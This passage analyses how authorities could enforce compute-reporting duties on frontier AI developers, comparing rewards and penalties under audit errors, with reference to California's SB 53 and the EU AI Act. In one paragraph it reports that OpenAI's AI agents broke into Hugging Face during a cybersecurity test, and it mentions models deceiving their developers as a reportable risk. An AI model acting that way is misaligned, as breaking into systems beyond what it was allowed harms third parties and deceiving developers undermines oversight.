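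Bills and inventories are more useful for showing that a developer stayed below the threshold of 10^26 operations than for showing that it exceeded it. Even at full speed, 6,000 H100s can perform only 9.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the auditor is confident that a developer had no other chips and trained for no longer than that, it can rule out a run above the threshold without checking training logs. For a developer with 16,000 chips, the maximum is well above the threshold, so the auditor has to find out how the developer used them.

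Cloud companies can supply records that the developer didn't write. They own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. Checking filed reports can't reveal a missing one, a problem described in the PCAOB's sampling standard, and cloud companies' records can help with this. However, it isn't always clear whose computing a cloud company's chips are doing. Epoch AI had to decide how to classify some chips, such as those that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, and estimates that its choice changes the affected developers' totals by around 10% to 25%.

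Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a fuller system for checking how companies divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses. Each company would log every job with its chip type, time, user and purpose, then publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. The summary would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as not improving its models' capabilities. A third-party auditor would verify the summary. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough if companies have a strong reason to mislead, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That figure comes from an argument about a design rather than results from a working system. It also applies to how a company divides its computing power, not to the size of one training run.

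Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it allocates computing power, and plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). One reason to want such checks is that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team later received only 1% to 2% (Arbel 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*).

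Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. California has passed a law to certify independent AI auditors, but the state's registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

### Where audit errors would come from

An auditor could raise a false alarm by assuming the wrong utilisation, counting stages of training that the law doesn't cover, or attributing a shared cluster to the wrong company. An auditor could miss a violation if records are incomplete or label training as something else, or if the computation is spread across several suppliers or many stages of training. The models of audit errors use a single false-alarm rate, f, and a single missed-violation rate, m, but under a compute threshold both rates depend heavily on how close a run is to the threshold.

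Suppose an auditor's estimates have a standard deviation of 15% of the true figure. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations then has a 23% chance of appearing to exceed the threshold of 10^26, while a run of 5 × 10^25 has almost none. A run of 11 × 10^25 has a 27% chance of appearing to fall short. An authority could avoid many of these disputes by asking for a figure from every developer whose run exceeded, say, half the threshold. Developers near 10^26 would then have to report whether or not they exceeded it, and the authority could reserve penalties for missing reports and for figures that were clearly wrong.

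California's law already protects some honest mistakes. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years, so an auditor could check it later.

### Does the threshold catch the right models?

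Kaplan's disclosure raises a more basic problem than measurement error, because some of the Claude models that took fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Even if every developer obeyed California's law and every audit were accurate, the state could still receive no report about such a model. The compliance rate would be 100%, and neither f nor m would reflect the omission.

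*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) says the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions California still faces. The law does cover some important models. Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement applies to most of the year's Claude models, not all, and thinks the strongest probably exceeded 10^26 operations. But Nesov guesses that recent improvements in training methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third, so a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would now take 10^26. On these figures, California's threshold would cover the first model to reach a new level of ability but could miss later models that were just as capable.

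Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, draws a similar conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He says Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might affect it more than most. That belief may also explain why Anthropic disclosed its figures when other laboratories keep theirs secret, since a low figure makes it look efficient. A developer that needed far more computation for a similar model would have less reason to disclose its figure.

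In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish gives this as an example of what the higher threshold missed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. A lower threshold might not have been enough, however, because SB 53 generally requires developers to report an incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception covers models that deceive their own developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. California did sue OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building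 AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The European threshold, a tenth of California's, should cover more of these models, and the Commission can add others that fall below it. The Commission describes this threshold as "currently under review" on its page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. California's law requires a yearly review of its definition of a frontier model, according to ZwillGen. A lower threshold would cover more developers and so require more audits.

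An authority could instead base the reporting duty on what a model can do. Kaplan discusses one measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in training methods. But it doesn't reflect the skills a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A count of operations has the advantage that an auditor can compare it with a cloud bill.

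### Rewards that exist or that people have proposed

No government seems to pay developers for reporting training computation. The nearest existing reward is lighter supervision in the European Union, where developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the AI Act's duties. The Commission supervises signatories mainly by checking that they follow the code, while other developers have to show by other means that they comply and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Like the strict and light groups in Harrington's model, this reward costs the authority very little. But developers receive it for signing and following the whole code, and compute reporting is only a small part of that.

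A legal safe harbour protects developers who meet a set standard from some claims. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against some injury lawsuits. Arbel suggests a weaker form, in which good safety practices gradually become the standard of "reasonable care" that courts use to judge negligence. Protection from lawsuits could be worth a lot to a large developer and requires no government spending, but people harmed by an AI system might lose compensation.

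Arbel proposes several other rewards:

- A tax credit for safety research, modelled on the one that encouraged drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases.
- A tax credit for customers who use certified AI systems, perhaps 10% of what they pay, which would also reach foreign developers that sell in the United States.
- An "AI Safety Charter" that gives safety leaders priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data.
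- A presidential medal and a public ranking of developers' safety achievements.

Arbel acknowledges that the tax credit for research has a serious monitoring problem. Research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, so an auditor may struggle to decide what qualifies. A compute figure is easier to define, so it is a better basis for a reward.

Arbel's evidence for recognition doesn't show that it makes workplaces safer. The evidence comes from a voluntary programme run by the US safety regulator, whose members get a flag and a listing on the regulator's website. Members' injury rates are about 50% below their industry averages, but, as with the EPA's Performance Track, workplaces have to meet the programme's standards to join, so they may already have been safer.

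In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage would prefer federal fines combined with incentives to report mistakes honestly, but also lists rewards that private companies could offer, such as lower insurance premiums. Another option is to pay whistleblowers, as financial regulators do. The payment would go to an employee instead of the developer, and it could help an authority learn about a training run missing from all the records it can see. California's law protects employees who report violations but doesn't pay them.

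Access to computing power might be a suitable reward for smaller developers. SB 53 set up a process for designing CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with a report due by January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. If California builds the cluster, the state could offer time on it to developers that file complete reports. The largest developers already have far more computing power than a public cluster is likely to offer, so they would probably care more about lighter supervision or legal protection.

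## Reward-then-penalty enforcement applied to compute reporting

The compliance condition for audits with errors can show how large a penalty a compute reporting duty would need. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the inputs for AI developers. Suppose that each of the twenty developers could gain $20 million a year by hiding a large training run. The authority audits half of them each year (p = 0.5), wrongly condemns 2% of the compliers it audits (f = 0.02) and clears 40% of the violators (m = 0.4). The smallest penalty that makes reporting worthwhile is then:

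20/[0.5 × (1 − 0.02 − 0.4)] = 20/0.29 ≈ $69 million

The penalty has to be more than three times the gain, mainly because a developer that hides a run has only a 30% chance of being caught in a given year. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Lower value | Penalty | Higher value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from hiding a run | $5 million | $17 million | $100 million | $345 million |
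| Audit probability | 25% | $138 million | 100% | $34 million |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | $67 million | 10% | $80 million |
| Missed-violation rate | 10% | $45 million | 70% | $143 million |

Missed violations matter more than false alarms in the table only because their rate is harder to guess.

### What existing penalties could deter

With the same audits, a penalty deters hiding only if the gain is less than 29% of the penalty. California's and New York's laws don't require compute figures, so this table shows what their maximum penalties would achieve if they did:

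| Maximum penalty | Amount | Largest gain it could deter |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.29 million |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $0.87 million |
| EU, developer with $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $87 million |

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of global turnover exceeds $69 million for any developer with turnover above $2.3 billion. The Commission may fine less than the maximum, and developers will respond to the fine they expect.

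California considered larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a $100 million training run, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. Even a $30 million penalty would deter hiding only if hiding gained the developer less than $8.7 million.

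### What the reward phase would cost

The authority could instead pay $69 million for each passed audit. If six of the twenty developers comply, about three compliers and three violators pass in an average year. The violators might, for example, file accurate reports on most of their runs and leave one out. Expected spending is:

0.5 × (6 × 0.98 + 14 × 0.4) × $69 million ≈ $396 million

Nearly half of this goes to violators. The next table compares rewards with penalties of the same size:

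| Developers that comply | Rewards paid | Of which to violators | Fines imposed | Of which on compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $396 million | $193 million | $294 million | $4 million |
| 15 | $576 million | $69 million | $114 million | $10 million |
| 20 | $676 million | 0 | $14 million | $14 million |

Auditing more often would not reduce spending on rewards. If the authority audited all twenty developers, it could halve each reward but would have to pay twice as many. But if audits missed only 10% of violations instead of 40%, the necessary reward would fall to $45 million and total spending with six compliers to about $165 million. The saving of $230 million would justify spending up to $23 million more on each of the ten audits. With perfect audits, rewards would cost $120 million.

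These error rates also weaken the cost argument for starting with rewards. If rewards and penalties have equal leverage, the switch point after accounting for audit errors is 17%, or between three and four developers. With six compliers, the authority should already be using penalties. If penalties have one and a half times the leverage of rewards, the switch point falls to zero, so penalties cost less from the start. An authority with audits this poor would need some other reason to start with rewards.

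Governments are unlikely to pay such sums to some of the world's richest companies, so rewards other than cash matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. Early access could be worth far more than $69 million to a large developer and cost the government little. However, a developer that depends on those chips would experience losing access as a penalty, even if the government described it as withholding a reward.

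The authority can also reward developers cheaply by inspecting them less often, but halving the audit probability would double the necessary penalty. Less frequent inspection therefore works best for developers that give the authority other reliable evidence, such as automatic logs from their data centres.

### What a report costs

Filling in a report costs far less than $20 million. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly compute reports in the Federal Register (2024), it estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. It thought at most fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds. With fifteen, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. With the audits in the example, a penalty of $230,000 would outweigh that cost, and California's $1 million limit would be more than enough.

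The department may have underestimated the work. Its questions also covered safety tests and the protection of model weights, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) objected that quarterly reports would be too heavy a burden and asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. But even at ten times the estimate, the cost would be $670,000 per company, a small part of $20 million.

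Estimates of the cost of complying with the whole EU AI Act are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for a system or model, and up to 17% of development costs. For a $100 million training run, 17% would be $17 million. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, three years before the Act came into force, and covers far more than compute reporting. The percentage probably falls as projects grow, since a compute report takes about as long for a large run as for a small one.

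Most of a $20 million gain from hiding a run would therefore have to come from benefits other than saved paperwork. A developer might want to keep its progress from rivals, or avoid the evaluations and security duties that apply once a model passes the threshold. The size of these benefits determines whether the necessary penalty is a few hundred thousand dollars or hundreds of millions, but no public figures exist for either.

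AI can reduce the cost of paperwork. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists filing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators among the tasks that AI agents could take over. It excludes physical work and legal waiting periods, which automation can't shorten. Lower paperwork costs would do little to persuade a developer to report a run it has a commercial reason to hide, because secrecy would be just as valuable to it.

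### What an audit costs

Regulators' budgets are far smaller than the rewards in the example. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants to enforce an earlier draft of the bill. Rewards of $396 million would be almost 200 times that budget. The eight staff included analysts and legal secretaries and would also have reviewed incident reports, so they could hardly have carried out ten thorough audits a year. The draft left audits to private firms, which developers would have hired from 2030.

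The European Commission has more staff. Its AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That was quick, but requesting documents takes much less work than auditing a developer's computing records.

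There is little evidence about how many violations such an authority would miss. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A hidden training run would have no outside victim to report it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most outside evaluators had only ordinary users' access at the end of 2025, and warns that auditors might by default not know about large training runs that a company hadn't announced. With such limited access, a missed-violation rate of 40% looks optimistic.

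Automation might help auditors more than it helps developers. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), three senior auditors who review 500 of about 100,000 financial statements each quarter cost $127,500 a year. Software that checks every statement would cost over 94% less, on the paper's assumptions. A compute authority could similarly use software to check every job in a developer's logs instead of a sample, but the software couldn't check a job that the developer kept out of the logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) still lists automated evidence collection at AI developers as a subject for research.

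*Automated Compliance* also proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once a tool can check compliance cheaply and accurately. Its example, a rule on dangerous biological capabilities, requires a tool that costs at most $10,000 per check and makes each kind of error at most 1% of the time. With 1% error rates, the penalty in the compute example would fall from $69 million to $41 million, and rewards with six compliers would total $124 million, almost all paid to compliers.

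A trigger of this kind could replace the compliance rate as the signal to move from rewards to penalties. The authority would then start fining when its audits were good enough and wouldn't need to estimate how many developers comply. It can test its audits on known cases. The tool may arrive too late, as *Automated Compliance* acknowledges. Developers that wanted to postpone penalties would also have a reason to make their records hard for the tool to read.

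### A few very unequal developers

Evolutionary models count every party equally, but some training runs matter much more than others. If eighteen developers report and the two that don't are responsible for 60% of the computation in large runs, compliance is 90% by headcount and 40% by computation. A scheme that switched from rewards to penalties at a set headcount could do so while the most important runs were still unreported.

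Developers can also comply in part. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. If these were divided evenly among twenty developers, each would have about five to fifteen. A developer could report all but one of its models and still appear fully compliant.

The gain from hiding a run probably also varies between developers. If it is $200 million for the leading developer and $1 million for the smallest, the necessary penalties are $690 million and $3.4 million. A penalty limit based on turnover can cover this range, but a fixed limit would be either too low for the leader or so high that it could ruin the smallest. Rewards are harder to adjust to each developer, because every developer would have a reason to exaggerate what reporting costs it.

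The authority can at least choose whom to audit. Suppose it still conducts ten audits a year, but always audits the five largest developers and picks five of the other fifteen at random. A penalty of $69 million then deters the five largest from hiding runs worth up to $40 million, and the others from hiding runs worth up to $13 million. This makes better use of the ten audits, provided the authority knows which developers are the largest.

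Compliance with a compute reporting duty may also start much higher than in the models. Twenty companies with legal departments will know about a new law, and the largest have reputations to protect. If fifteen would report in the first year without any incentive, a reward phase would cost $576 million, most of which would go to developers that would have reported anyway. Participation in Medicare's reporting scheme started at only 15%, but many of the professionals it covered had little at stake.

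Under the Commerce Department's proposal, a company that had once reported a large run or cluster would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row. Filing nothing during that period would have been a violation that an authority could detect without an audit. This check wouldn't have covered a company that never filed a first report.

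### Leaving, or staying just below the threshold

Penalties give developers a reason to keep training runs below the compute threshold. Yew and colleagues call this "FLOP-gaming" and describe several methods, including distilling a small model from a large one and spreading training across many devices to make the total hard to measure. They classify such tactics as "avoision", behaviour that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Their examples are mostly hypothetical because they found little documentation of FLOP-gaming under the AI Act. However, the tactics have become more practical. When legislators drafted the Act, initial training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and later stages of training.

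Rewards could instead tempt developers to cross the threshold. Suppose that a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and that the authority rewards reports on runs above 10^26. A run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2023, so the extra computation would have cost about $10 million then, and would cost less today. In the example, a complier gains about $14 million a year on average from the reward, after subtracting the $20 million that secrecy was worth. The developer would therefore gain about $4 million by making its run larger than it needed to be. The authority could avoid this by paying each developer a fixed amount for a complete report of all its runs.

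Moving abroad is less attractive for companies that sell worldwide, because the AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them. To avoid the Act, a developer would have to give up European customers or disguise its sales to them. Yew and colleagues suggest ways to disguise sales, such as having people outside the EU use a system's output to make decisions that affect people inside it. Smaller companies may leave the EU market instead. *Automated Compliance* cites a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to exit. Making an app costs far less than training a large model, so this is weak evidence about the leading developers, but it may be more relevant to the smallest ones.

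A register of known developers can also miss newcomers. The leading AI companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of the rest must be spread over many uses, but there is enough of it to supply a twenty-first large developer.

### Will the authority keep its promise?

A reward-then-penalty scheme depends on developers believing that the penalties will come. If they think there is a 50% chance that fines will start on time, the announced penalty has to double, from $69 million to $138 million, to have the same effect in the first year.

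The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on the planned date, a year after the duties took effect. But it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 describes. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025. Legislators in California and New York cut their maximum penalties by 90% before the penalties applied to anyone.

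Budget pressure would push an authority to stop paying rewards. With rewards of $69 million and full compliance, switching to penalties would save $676 million a year. The greater risk is that the authority would end the rewards and then delay the penalties, leaving developers with no incentive to comply. A law could prevent this by setting the same date for the last reward and the first penalty, as long as the legislature didn't change the law.

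### Three ways to enforce the duty

Penalties from the start make sense when an authority can list nearly all the regulated parties by name. A fixed fine of $69 million doesn't shrink when there are many violators, so it avoids the weakness of penalties in Chen and colleagues' model. The authority also pays no rewards to undetected violators. But a new authority makes its worst mistakes in its first years. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would wrongly fine a compliant developer about once every five years, and at 10%, about once a year. A mistaken fine of $69 million could bankrupt a small developer. Fining developers only for failing to file, and leaving disputed figures until later, would reduce this risk, but it would do little to reveal a run missing from an otherwise complete report.

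Voluntary commitments can start without new legislation, and they give developers no reason to leave. Some companies already disclose useful information, as Anthropic did about its 2026 models, but voluntary disclosure comes from the companies that gain by it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that participation in outside assessments is concentrated among a few developers, and that evaluators depend on those companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Rewards would attract more companies but wouldn't solve this problem, because the developer with the most valuable secret would still be the last to join. Cash rewards would also have to continue indefinitely.

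Paying first is easiest to justify as a way for the authority to learn while its mistakes do little harm, as Medicare did in its first year. A payment for each passed audit also gives developers a reason to open their records early. A year without fines, which the EU has just tried, limits the harm from mistakes without requiring payments, but it gives developers no such reason.

Such payments could be modest if they only covered paperwork. If reporting cost $67,000, the authority could offer $230,000 for each passed audit. It would then spend about $1.3 million a year if six developers complied and $2.3 million if twenty did, which is similar to the enforcement budget California expected. A $230,000 payment wouldn't persuade a developer that gains $20 million from secrecy, so the later penalties would still have to be close to $69 million. The EU can already fine large developers that much,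 but California and New York would have to raise their penalty limits at least twentyfold.
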